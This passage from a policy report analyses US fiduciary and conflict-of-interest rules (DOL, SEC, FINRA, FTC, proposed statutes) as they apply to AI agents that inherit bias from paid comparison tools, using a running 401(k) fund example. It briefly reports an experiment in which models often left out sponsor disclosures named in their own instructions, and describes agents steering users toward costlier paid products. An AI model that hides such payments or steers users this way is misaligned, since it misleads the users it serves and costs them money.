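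In 2024 the department replaced the test with a broader definition that would have covered one-time 401(k) rollovers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). It was the department's third attempt since 2010 to redefine an advice fiduciary, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026). Industry groups sued, and two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule in July 2024, before it took effect.

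Those courts cancelled the rule on 12 and 17 March 2026. The second order, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order and Final Judgment* (2026), granted a motion that the government did not oppose. On 18 March the department removed the rule from the federal code and restored the five-part test. The US Department of Labor (2026) said it had "no current plans" for new rulemaking on the subject. It argued that the 2024 rule had wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries where no relationship of trust and confidence existed.

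The department also withdrew a 2020 interpretation under which a first piece of rollover advice could count as "regular" if it began a continuing relationship. Courts had already rejected that reading. The accompanying exemption remains in effect in its original form.

The 1975 test still applied in late November 2026. The department proposed a new rule on 23 November, but Almazora (2026) reports in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* that it concerns the use of environmental and social criteria in choosing a plan's investments. It would not change who is a fiduciary for giving advice.

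The old test is hard to apply to an AI agent. A user who asks once about moving $50,000 out of a 401(k) probably receives no fiduciary advice under it. If the user instead asked the agent to review the plan's investments every month, the advice would be regular, and whether it was fiduciary would depend on the test's other conditions. A deployer might argue that no mutual understanding exists because its terms tell users not to rely on the answers.

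### What happened when the duty changed

Researchers have measured how a stricter duty affects sales and advice. The clearest evidence comes from annuities, contracts in which an insurer takes a customer's savings and pays them back later, often as retirement income. The value of a variable annuity depends on the investments the buyer chooses within it.

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examines sales of variable annuities, for which insurers usually pay brokers more to sell the expensive versions. It estimates that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the Labor Department proposed an earlier rule that would have made these brokers fiduciaries, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%.

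InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that the department proposed the rule in April 2015, and that sales of all variable annuities dropped 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion, between the first quarter of that year and the first quarter of 2016. The expected rule was apparently enough to change what brokers sold, because the department didn't issue the final version until April 2016. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2018.

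These totals don't show how many customers bought a cheaper annuity and how many bought none. If expensive annuities made up about 36% of sales at the start, their decline would account for the whole $6 billion fall in sales. If they made up more than that, sales of cheaper ones must have risen. Comparing two quarters also can't separate the proposal's effect from other changes in the market. The shift towards cheaper products is better evidence for the rule's influence than the fall in total sales, because a general loss of interest in annuities would not by itself reduce sales of expensive ones so much more.

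*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses differences between US states instead of a change over time. It compares individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out at a later date, in states where broker-dealers owe a fiduciary duty under common law and states where they do not. The duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points and reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. On $50,000, that gain is worth $125 a year, half of what the user loses in the fund example.

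The drop in the number of firms could itself explain part of the gain. A fiduciary duty adds fixed costs, such as lawyers and record-keeping, and these may drive out firms whose advice was worse than average. It also makes lawsuits over bad advice more likely, which would improve the advice of firms that stay. The distinction matters to regulators because a licence fee might do as well if only the fixed costs mattered. Bhattacharya and colleagues modelled firms' decisions to enter the market and found that both effects contributed. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter.

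Schoar's trained visitors in the Boston area also received less biased advice from advisers with a fiduciary duty. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of broker-dealers across states, because people choose whether to work as fiduciaries, and those who do may have been more scrupulous to begin with. Broker-dealers don't choose their state's common law in the same way.

Britain went further and banned commissions. Since the start of 2013, a reform called the Retail Distribution Review has required financial advisers there to charge clients openly for investment advice. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that product prices had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions. Funds with low or no commissions could also compete on more equal terms. But advisers' own charges had probably risen, at least for some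 clients.

After the ban, clients could see what they paid for advice, but the total saving seems to have been small. Fedorova, in *Retail investment fees in UK remain above 2.5% a year*, reports an estimate by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton for an investor who bought both advice and products from one large fund group. The yearly cost fell from 2.86% just before the ban to 2.56%, or from £1,430 to £1,280 on £50,000.

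Opponents of such bans warn that people with modest savings will lose access to advice, since few will pay several hundred pounds up front for something that used to look free. The British figures don't show a lasting collapse. According to MoneyAge's *FCA publishes evaluation of work on financial advice market*, there were 35,000 advisers in 2012 and 36,400 in 2019. About 4.1 million adults had received advice by the time of that evaluation, up from 3.1 million in 2017. But the client count starts four years after the ban, so it can't show how many people lost their adviser at the time, and some advisers may have left before 2012 because they knew the ban was coming.

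Access to advice was narrow in any case, since 4.1 million is only 8% of British adults. King's *FCA warns of 'significant price clustering'* reports the regulator's findings that firms offered similar services at similar prices, which limited how many people sought advice, and that 90% of clients received ongoing advice. Someone who wanted one-off advice had few options. An AI agent could serve that person cheaply, so it matters whether it passes on the conflicts that the ban removed from human advisers.

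The Netherlands has also banned commissions, but the evidence about both countries comes partly from interested groups. *The Case for Banning Commissions* (2019), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that Dutch and British experience supports an EU-wide ban because it reduces advisers' conflicts and encourages them to sell better-value products. BVI (2023), the German fund industry's association, reports regressions in which bans had no effect on investors' portfolio returns and reduced the share of people who invested in funds. BVI's members sell many funds through advisers who earn commissions. Its result on returns is compatible with the British estimate, because a saving of 0.3 percentage points a year is hard to detect amid market fluctuations.

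In 2014 Britain also stopped fund companies from sharing their fees with the online platforms through which many people buy funds. This second ban is closer to the problem of paid tools because it ended payments to services that list and recommend products, whether or not investors use them through a human adviser.

### The fund example under each standard

In the fund example, the paid tool selects the more expensive of two equivalent funds and the deployer's agent passes that selection on to the user, but the deployer earns nothing from it. The deployer's duty to the user depends on what kind of company it is.

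Suppose first that the deployer is a registered investment adviser. It can't blame the software, because the SEC holds automated advisers to the same duty as human ones. The duty of loyalty has little bearing here, since the adviser has no interest in the expensive fund. If the adviser knows that the tool is paid, it should probably tell the client, because it must disclose all material facts about the relationship. Even with disclosure, it must still reasonably believe that the fund is in the client's best interest. If the two funds are equivalent, nothing about the expensive one justifies the extra $250 a year, so the recommendation fails that test unless the adviser had a good reason for not knowing about the cheaper one.

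A broker-dealer that offered the same agent would reach a similar result under its care obligation. Naming a fund for a particular customer's $50,000 is very likely a recommendation, and the firm needs a reasonable basis for it that takes cost into account. It is less clear that the fund family's payment to the tool gives the broker a conflict of interest under the rule, which defines the term much as the SEC's staff bulletin does. The payment arguably skews the broker's program, and the definition covers unconscious influence, but the rest of the rule addresses firms that put their own interests first.

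The two kinds of firm could treat the user differently after a year. Suppose the cheaper fund was missing from the tool's catalogue when the user first asked but was added later. An adviser that manages the account for a yearly fee should find it at a review and stop the loss. A broker that has not agreed to monitor the account has no duty to look again, and the user keeps paying $250 a year.

The best-interest standard for brokers has an advantage over fiduciary duty when a firm's agent can choose only from a catalogue of funds that pay to be listed. The standard requires the firm to disclose any material limits on the securities it may recommend, and its wording doesn't depend on who set those limits. The catalogue is arguably such a limit, even if another company created it. To disclose it, the firm would have to find out how the catalogue was made.

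The third deployer is a general assistant company registered as neither a broker-dealer nor an investment adviser. Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply to it. The Advisers Act could, because it covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, but the Act excludes genuine publishers. In Lowe v. SEC (1985), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion protected investment newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. An agent that names a fund to match a user's age, savings and risk tolerance is instead tailoring its advice to that user. On the other hand, users pay the company for help with all kinds of tasks, and its terms tell them not to treat the answers as professional advice. The SEC's 2019 interpretation offers little help because it leaves open how far the Act covers various kinds of impersonal advice.

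If the Act doesn't apply, the user can rely only on general consumer law and the contract. The FTC could act against the tool's provider for presenting a paid ranking as neutral, as it did with LendEDU. It would have a harder case against the deployer, which took no money and may have said nothing false.

The tool's provider might itself be an investment adviser and so owe a fiduciary duty. But an adviser's obligations depend on the functions it has agreed to perform for a client, and the provider has no agreement with the user. Its client, if it has one, may be the deployer. A ranking that is the same for everyone would also look like impersonal advice. The argument that the provider owes the user a duty is stronger if the agent sends the tool the user's age, income and goals and gets back a recommendation based on them. However, sending more personal details also gives a paid provider more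 to exploit.

### Whether the firm must ask who pays its tool

In a related dispute from the early years of robo-advisers, Ji argued that these programs could meet the duty of care as the law stood. Many people in the investment business had said that a program could never take enough care to be a fiduciary, since it asked a few questions and had no other information about the client. Ji thought regulators should worry about loyalty instead, because a firm can program its existing conflicts into an algorithm, and proposed a stricter disclosure rule to make those conflicts visible. The later cases against Schwab and Ally bear out Ji's warning about loyalty.

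The deployer in the fund example inherits a conflict, but it is loyal in the sense that it has no stake in the user's choice. If a rule made it disclose its own conflicts, it would have nothing to report. Its failure is one of care, because it trusts a source it hasn't examined. For agents that rely on outside tools, care is therefore at least as hard a question as loyalty.

Neither of the SEC's standards expressly requires a firm to find out how a software supplier earns its money. The SEC describes the duty to investigate as applying to the investment, not to the source of the recommendation. A firm could argue that if its agent reads both funds' official documents and compares their charges, the supplier's source of income makes no difference. This argument is sound for an agent that checks everything independently, because it has used the tool only as a list of suggestions.

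The argument fails when the agent relies on the tool's judgment or on its catalogue. As in the earlier Bayes' rule example, a recommendation from a paid tool deserves much less confidence than the same recommendation from a nearly neutral one. A firm that doesn't know which kind of tool it is using can't know whether its belief in the fund is reasonable. And if the tool leaves out funds that don't pay it, the firm's information is incomplete in the way the SEC says an adviser must guard against. The SEC has punished advisers who recommended securities without investigating them independently or reasonably.

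Other guidance supports the same conclusion but does not settle the question. SEC examiners criticised advisers that had no procedures for assessing the robo-advisers they rented. In June 2024, FINRA reminded brokerages that its rules apply to generative AI whether a firm builds it or obtains it from another company, but its notice did not tell them to ask whether sellers pay the supplier. The SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, discussed in the next section, would have dealt more directly with conflicts in firms' technology.

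On the most defensible reading, a firm can either verify a tool's results against sources that the payer doesn't control or learn enough about the provider's income and catalogue to decide how far to trust the tool. An investment adviser that does neither risks a finding of negligence, because the SEC wouldn't have to show that the adviser meant to mislead anyone. How much checking is reasonable would depend on the stakes. A firm should do more for a tool that selects funds for retirement savings than for one that converts currencies.

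Asking the provider may not be enough. The provider can refuse to answer, or can answer truthfully about its own contracts while a data supplier further up the chain takes the payment, much as interest on Ally's clients' cash passed through an outside broker. If an agent chooses a different tool for every request, its adviser would also need to review providers it has never heard of and explain conflicts that change daily. A retail client could hardly give informed consent to them. To comply, the adviser would probably have to restrict the agent to a short list of tools the adviser had already examined, which would make the agent less useful.

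## The SEC's proposed rule on predictive data analytics, its withdrawal and later proposals

Existing US rules let investment firms keep many conflicts of interest as long as they disclose them. On 26 July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for firms that use software to deal with investors. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have required a firm whose software put the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests to remove the conflict or cancel its effect, even if clients knew about the conflict. The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to two, along party lines, according to the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade association. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

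Predictive data analytics is software that uses patterns in large sets of data to predict events or people's behavior. The SEC's concern about it grew partly out of trading apps. In 2021 the SEC asked the public about prompts, game-like features and other designs that might encourage people to trade too much, and received more than 2,300 comments. By 2023 it also named large language models among the technologies it meant to cover.

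### How the rule would have worked

The proposal contained two nearly identical rules, one for broker-dealers and one for registered investment advisers. Their reach depended on three definitions.

The proposed rule defined *covered technology* as any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The definition included language models, software licensed from other companies, and spreadsheets that used past market returns to suggest a mix of investments. It excluded web pages that only show an account balance and chatbots that only reset passwords.

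An *investor interaction* was almost any contact with an investor, including trades a firm made in a client's account without asking first. The definition applied whether the investor used the software directly or a broker passed on its output in an email. It also covered messages that were not recommendations, such as a news alert about a share the investor owned. It excluded interactions that served only legal or clerical purposes.

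A *conflict of interest* would have existed whenever a firm used covered technology that "takes into consideration an interest of" the firm or of an individual associated with it, such as an employee. One factor in the firm's favour among thousands would have created a conflict, even if the software's suggestion was the best one for the client.

Finding a conflict did not mean that the firm had to remove it. The firm would have had to take three steps:

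1. Evaluate every actual or reasonably foreseeable use of the technology with investors, and look for conflicts. This included testing the technology before first using it, before any material change, and periodically afterwards.
2. Decide whether each conflict put the interest of the firm or its employees ahead of investors' interests.
3. Promptly eliminate any conflict that did, or neutralise its effect.

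The SEC illustrated the second step with the example of a financial model that shows the performance fee an adviser would earn from an investment. Including the fee is a conflict under the definition but need not hurt the client. If the model rejected good investments because the fee would be too small, the adviser would be putting its own interest ahead of the client's.

To eliminate a conflict, a firm could stop taking the payment or hide it from the software. To neutralise one, it could leave the payment in the formula and add a counterweight in the investor's favour. For example, suppose that a deployer receives $125 a year in revenue sharing when a user puts $50,000 into the 0.60% fund, and that its agent ranks funds by this invented formula:

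score = 3 × deployer's revenue − user's yearly charge

The expensive fund scores 3 × 125 − 300 = 75 and the 0.10% fund scores 0 − 50 = −50, so the agent recommends the expensive one. If the deployer deletes its revenue from the formula, the scores become −300 and −50. If the deployer instead doubles the weight on the user's charge, they become −225 and −100. In both cases, the agent recommends the 0.10% fund.

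But the counterweight is less reliable than deletion. A third fund that charged 0.30% and paid the deployer the same $125 would score 3 × 125 − 2 × 150 = 75 and beat the cheap fund, although it would cost the user $100 more a year. A deployer that chose neutralisation would therefore have to test the formula on every fund it might recommend. Using revenue only to break ties would also have been risky, because the SEC's examples of putting the firm first included software that gives more prominence to investments that are profitable for the firm than to others of equal quality.

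The proposed rule would also have required firms to write down their procedures, review them at least once a year, and keep records of each covered technology, each test, and each time they altered or switched off the software. These records would have given examiners the kind of evidence that outsiders lack when they test a deployed assistant.

### Why the SEC did not want to rely on disclosure

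The SEC cited its case against Schwab, which concerned what the company had failed to tell its robo-adviser clients about the cash in their portfolios. Under the proposed rule, Schwab would also have had to ask whether its revenue target put its own interest ahead of theirs. If so, disclosing more in its brochure would not have been enough. Schwab would have had to change how it decided how much of their portfolios to hold in cash, or offset the effect.

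The SEC proposed going beyond disclosure because software can contact many people quickly, learn their preferences and change its behaviour as it learns. It said an accurate account of the resulting conflicts could be long, technical and soon out of date. It also said software is easier to correct than a salesperson, because a firm can run it with and without a given factor (A/B testing) and then adjust the weights. The rule would have left existing disclosure duties in force.

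The book-choice experiment supports part of this reasoning, since labels had no statistically significant effect on sponsored choices. But the rule relied on firms being able to measure their software's bias well enough to cancel it. That is easy for the formula above and much harder for a language model whose answers vary between attempts.

Regulation Best Interest requires broker-dealers to mitigate conflicts such as those created by a salesperson's bonus, but not those created by the firm's own interest in what its software recommends. The 2023 proposal would have covered both and, as ICI noted, set essentially the same standard for brokers and advisers.

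### A payment that never reaches the firm

In the running fund example, a fund family pays the comparison tool's provider and the deployer earns nothing. If the deployer were a broker-dealer or a registered adviser, the agent would be covered technology and advising the user would be an investor interaction. The tool would probably be covered technology too, since the definition included software from outside suppliers. Whether a conflict of interest existed would then depend on whose interest the software took into account.

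| Who gains if the user buys the 0.60% fund | Conflict under the 2023 definition? |
|---|---|
| The deployer, through revenue sharing that the agent takes into account | Yes |
| An employee of the deployer, through a bonus that the agent takes into account | Yes |
| The deployer, through a share of the tool provider's fee | Probably, because the SEC counted revenue that software considers indirectly |
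| The deployer's sister company, which runs the tool | Unclear |
| Only the fund family and an unrelated tool provider | No |

The last row shows the inherited conflict. The rule's text covers only "an interest of the investment adviser" or of individuals associated with it, and the corresponding rule for brokers has the same limit. The tool provider is outside both groups, so its interest would not have counted. Under this rule, the deployer would have had to evaluate and test its agent, but it could have correctly recorded that it found no conflict and kept recommending the expensive fund.

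A footnote in the release supports this reading. The SEC gave the example of software that wrongly favoured the firm because it used outdated, higher prices for other companies' products and current prices for the firm's own. That would be a conflict even if it was unintentional. If the same kind of error favoured another company's product, the SEC wrote, it "would not result in a conflict under the proposed rules", although the firm's other duties would still apply.

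The SEC accepted that firms weigh the cost of technology when they decide whether to deploy it, and said that this alone would fall outside the rule. This largely rules out the argument that a deployer gains from a seller-funded tool because the tool is free to use.

The proposed definition of a conflict of interest covered the interests of a firm's associated individuals but not those of its affiliates, meaning companies in the same corporate group. The SEC acknowledged that many of its past cases had involved affiliates' interests, and it asked the public whether to add them to the definition.

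Two other questions in the release came closer to addressing inherited conflicts. The SEC asked whether a conflict should exist when software considers "any factor which is not directly in the interest of the investor". A tool that ranked funds by what their sellers paid would meet that test no matter who received the money. The SEC also asked whether firms should examine data from another company's software, which might "incorporate its own conflicts of interest". It raised the second idea as a possible condition on an exemption for very large data sets, and never turned either idea into a rule.

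The wider definition would have made firms record a huge number of harmless conflicts, because almost every data supplier has some interest that isn't the investor's, if only in keeping its costs down. A narrower alternative would cover payments from sellers of the products that the software ranks. This would include the fund family's payment without treating every supplier's ordinary business decisions as a conflict.

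The proposal might still have helped the user indirectly. If a firm licensed software without seeing its code, the SEC expected it to read the documentation and, above all, to test for functions the documentation left out. A deployer that ran such tests might have noticed that the tool kept preferring expensive funds. The deployer's existing duty of care requires a reasonable basis for recommending those funds, which it would then have had trouble claiming.

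The testing requirement would also have been hard to meet with an agent that picks new tools as it works. The rule would have required a new test for any material change. The SEC gave adding a type of investment as an example, and asked whether a big change in the underlying data should also count. If connecting a new tool had counted, a firm could not have let its agent consult a fund screener it had found in a registry seconds earlier.

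### The arguments over the proposal

Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, presented the proposed rule in *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* as building on firms' existing duty not to put their own interests first. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, pointed out in *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* (2023) that people who once heard recommendations from a human might now get push notifications on their phones. This shift matters because Regulation Best Interest applies to recommendations, and a notification may influence a customer without being one.

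Two commissioners, Mark Uyeda and Hester Peirce, dissented. In *Statement on the Proposals*, Uyeda (2023) called the rule "breathtakingly broad". He argued that its wording could cover a desk calculator or even an abacus, and that firms would spend countless hours documenting why such tools had no conflicts. Some firms, he argued, might give up useful automation to avoid the paperwork.

The SEC answered that the effort could match the risk. A firm with a simple spreadsheet might need only to check whether the formula included the firm's own revenue. The SEC also defended its broad definition of a conflict, arguing that a firm can't tell which of a thousand factors does harm until it has looked. This is a good reason to evaluate complex software, but it does little to justify keeping records on a calculator. The SEC could have met much of the objection by exempting simple tools whose workings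 anyone can inspect.

Uyeda also considered the rule unnecessary because the SEC had adopted Regulation Best Interest and interpreted advisers' fiduciary duty only four years earlier. He thought the SEC should have written a narrower rule for any interactions that fell outside those standards. The proposed rule overlapped with them heavily for advisers' recommendations but less for brokers' notifications, as the SEC's supporters had said, so the two sides were closer on that point than the vote suggests.

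In a dissent, Peirce (2023) objected to the SEC's "loss of faith" in disclosure and in investors' ability to think for themselves. She also accused the SEC of being hostile to technology, replacing principles with detailed instructions, and not caring whether firms could comply. The SEC denied singling out any technology and left firms to choose how to test and correct their software.

Compliance would have been especially difficult for firms using language models. The SEC acknowledged that a firm might not know exactly what was in a model's training data, and that using an opaque system would probably break the rule if the firm could not identify all the conflicts in it. Training data drawn from much of the internet very likely includes the firm's own advertising. The SEC suggested adding features that explain the model's answers, or limiting who could use the model and for what. It also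 asked whether to exempt very broad training data, such as all books in English. Without that exemption, firms might have had to give up language models for advice or claim more certainty about them than they had.

The 2023 proposal's legal basis was a section of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act that lets the SEC prohibit or restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes". Critics could ask whether a rule that covered nearly all investment software was limited to "certain" conflicts. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down separate SEC rules for advisers to private funds and held that this section concerns retail customers. After that decision, the proposal's protections for investors in private funds would have been hard to defend, though its protections for retail customers would have been easier to defend.

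Uyeda also complained that the SEC had fallen into a habit of proposing extreme measures and then adopting different ones whose details the public had never seen. The same complaint would have applied to any late attempt to cover tool providers' interests. The release mentioned that possibility only in its questions, so software suppliers would have had little warning that a final rule might depend on their income.

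### Withdrawal, along with a rule on outsourcing

The comment period ended on 10 October 2023. There was talk of a new version in 2024, but the SEC published only a correction to the original that March. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), dated 12 June, announced that the SEC did not intend to issue a final rule. If the SEC wants to regulate the subject in future, it will have to issue a new proposal.

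The SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), published five days later, lists 13 other proposals that the SEC dropped at the same time, on subjects including cybersecurity, shareholder votes and the prices that stock exchanges charge. None of the proposed rules had taken effect, so the withdrawal removed no existing protection. The SEC could still bring cases over hidden conflicts in software, as it did against Ally in 2026.

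One of the 13 proposals, an October 2022 rule on outsourcing by registered investment advisers, was more relevant to inherited conflicts than the analytics rule. It would have barred advisers from outsourcing certain services without first meeting minimum requirements. In some cases, an adviser would have needed reasonable assurance that the outside company could meet the legal standards for advisers. The SEC would also have collected information about these service providers on its forms.

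The outsourcing rule didn't depend on whether the adviser had an interest in the outcome. In the fund example, the adviser earns nothing from the expensive fund, so it would have had no conflict under the analytics rule. But if fund selection counted as a covered service, the outsourcing rule would have required the adviser to vet the comparison tool's provider before relying on it. Any serious vetting would include asking how the provider makes money.

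But that result was not certain. The SEC's short descriptions of the outsourcing rule mention general standards and requirements but not payments from sellers. A provider could be competent, secure and punctual and still take money from a fund family. The rule also applied only to advisers, so it would not have covered a broker-dealer using the same tool. Vetting a provider in advance suits a long contract better than a tool that an agent calls once.

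Brokers have some comparable guidance from FINRA, which the withdrawal did not affect. In August 2021, FINRA told them that they must still supervise a task when they hire an outside company to do it. In that guidance and its 2024 notice on generative AI, FINRA holds a brokerage responsible for an agent it rents but does not specifically tell it to find out who pays the agent's tools.

### What the SEC has done since

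Since the withdrawal, the SEC has dealt with firms' use of AI mainly through examinations. In July, Nicodemus (2026) reported in *By creating a new AI and exams position* that the SEC had created a post covering AI and examinations, and suggested that the agency might be preparing to enforce its marketing rule for advisers more strictly. In October, the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

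SEC examiners have been asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI, as InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reported in November. Many firms may be unprepared for these questions, since *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) found that few had clear policies on human oversight or on how outside suppliers should handle cybersecurity.

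Questions like these could lead an examiner to a paid tool, but a firm might train its staff well, protect its clients' data and review every recommendation without learning that a fund family pays its comparison service. To find inherited conflicts, an examiner would have to ask for a list of the tools an agent can call and each provider's sources of income.

Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, for the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice from AI agents that trade. They wrote that agentic trading on retail platforms raises serious questions about broker-dealers' responsibilities and the accountability of AI developers. A letter from members of the minority can't compel the SEC to write a rule, but this one covers AI developers, whom the 2023 proposal did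 not directly regulate.

### A duty of loyalty for developers and deployers

Most agents that shop or book travel are outside the SEC's authority. In August 2026, Genasci Smith and colleagues proposed that Congress make the developers and deployers of some consumer agents fiduciaries, with a duty of loyalty to their users. They argue that disclosure alone isn't enough because it helps only people who have the time and skill to judge it and an alternative to turn to. Users may also never see the options an agent rejected.

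They don't expect courts to create this duty from existing law. The law treats software as its user's instrument, so an AI agent can't owe the user any duty. A company that offers the agent is unlikely to be the user's legal agent either, because that relationship requires the user to control the company directly. A statute would have to impose the duty, and it would fall on companies because software has no money to pay damages.

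The proposal has four main obligations:

- Developers and deployers would disclose any material commercial relationship they have with outside service providers that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
- They would not let the agent steer users towards their own products or commercial partners in ways that materially harm the user's interests.
- They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
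- They would get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The duty would apply only while an agent acts on a user's behalf, and only within the delegated task. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this limit from ERISA, the retirement law, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. They would start with health care and finance, where professionals already have such duties.

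In the fund example, the disclosure obligation would not cover the fund family's payment to the tool's provider, because it covers relationships between the deployer and its service providers. The deployer could truthfully disclose that it uses the tool and receives nothing from it. The ban on steering has a similar limit, because the fund family isn't the deployer's partner. The general duty to act in the user's best interests might still apply, since a deployer that never examined its tool may have failed the user. A court would have to decide whether that failure was disloyalty or only carelessness.

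A small change in wording would close most of this gap. The statute could require disclosure of payments between sellers and any service whose ranking or advice the agent relied on, if the deployer knew of the payments or could have discovered them with reasonable effort. Requiring disclosure of every payment would make deployers liable for failing to disclose payments hidden several companies up the chain, while requiring disclosure only of known payments would give deployers a reason not to ask about them.

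The obligation on data would do little to stop a paid tool from exploiting what the agent reveals about the user's budget, because it binds developers and deployers, not the tool's provider. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend a separate federal privacy law that would regulate how companies pass on personal data and limit agents to the data a task needs.

Asking the user to approve important actions would not help much either because, as with ChatGPT Wallet, the user would see what the agent was about to buy but not what the tool had left out.

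The study of annuity sales in different US states suggests that such a duty would improve advice but also keep some firms out, which could leave the market for agents to a few large companies. Sellers could then have more reason to pay those companies, because one agreement would reach so many users.

Another objection is that "best interests" is hard to define for a general-purpose assistant. A financial adviser can ask about age, savings and risk tolerance, but someone who asks an agent for a tent may care about weight, colour or delivery by Friday without saying so. Developers also can't see every tool that another company connects to their model, so they would have to police their customers or accept liability for choices they did not make. Starting with finance and health care avoids some of these problems but leaves out hotels, books and most of the other goods for which researchers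 have measured bias.

Private lawsuits would rarely enforce the duty because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge, users can't see this kind of harm and each usually loses little. They would therefore also require companies to notify the FTC of incidents such as an agent booking a costly partner hotel. This works for harm the company knows about, but a deployer that doesn't know its hotel search takes commissions would see an ordinary booking and not report it.

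### Senator Warner's draft bill

Senator Mark Warner put forward a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. It was still a discussion draft in August, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. Under the draft, companies that provide agents would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of trusted providers that meet basic privacy and security standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop ways to verify an agent's identity and to give it permissions that expire or that the user can revoke.

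The draft also prohibits conduct that "benefit[s] the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". The "custodial user agent" is the agent acting for the user, which in practice means the company behind it. The prohibition covers a travel agent program that books a hotel owned by that company. It probably doesn't cover a program that books an expensive hotel because an unrelated search tool took a commission, since the benefit goes to the hotel and the tool. The SEC's 2023 definition had the same limit, since it also depended on whether the firm itself gained.

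Registration would make it easier to find out who is responsible for an agent, but it would not by itself reveal how the agent's tools earn money. The MCP registry has the same limitation, since it confirms a provider's name but doesn't show how the provider's tools earn money. A government list of "trusted" providers might make matters worse if users assumed the recommendations were unbiased, because the listed companies would have met standards only for privacy and security. The FTC could reduce this risk by requiring registered companies to list the commercial tools their agents use and to state what they know about payments from sellers.

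Genasci Smith and colleagues find a different weakness in the draft, which would not require registered companies to adopt NIST's standard once it exists. They want Congress to make adoption a condition of registration. Adoption would help a bank or shop confirm what a user had authorised an agent to do. This would prevent unauthorised purchases but would not address inherited conflicts, which affect purchases the user has authorised. Registration could also burden individuals who publish open-source agents, and the draft's value would depend on how the FTC treated them.

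### What the FTC's endorsement guides could reach

The FTC's existing endorsement guides, which don't depend on a new statute, call for disclosure of connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of an endorsement. For example, a blogger who recommends a tent and earns a commission on it should say so. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guides should in theory apply to AI agents too, but no one yet knows whether or how the FTC will enforce them, especially when an agent acts without the user's direct involvement.

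The guides address inherited conflicts better than the SEC's proposal and the Warner draft because they focus on the connection behind a recommendation rather than the deployer's profit. In the fund example, the comparison tool recommends a fund whose seller pays the tool's provider. The provider should disclose that payment if the recommendation counts as an endorsement.

A provider's disclosure may not reach the user, because the provider communicates with the agent. The provider might include "we receive compensation from some funds" in the tool's result, and the agent might leave that sentence out of its summary for the user. The provider would have disclosed the payment, and the deployer would have no connection of its own to disclose. In the flight-booking experiment, models often omitted such disclosures even though their own instructions named the sponsors.

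The FTC could say that a company whose agent repeats a paid endorsement should also repeat the disclosure. This would be easy where the tool states the payment in a standard field, since software could copy it into the answer. It would be unfair to a company whose tool provider had concealed the payment, so the provider should be responsible in that case. Users might also start to ignore the notices if every answer included several.

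Beyond the guides, the FTC has general authority to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its AI cases in 2024 included one against DoNotPay, which had exaggerated what its "AI lawyer" could do, and others against companies that promised customers easy income. As Genasci Smith and colleagues observe, those cases concerned false advertising of AI products, not whose interests the products served. The FTC has also used its power over unfair practices against manipulative website designs and apps that took users' data. It could try to extend that power to agents that favour their owners. For an inherited conflict, the tool's provider would still be easier to pursue than the deployer.
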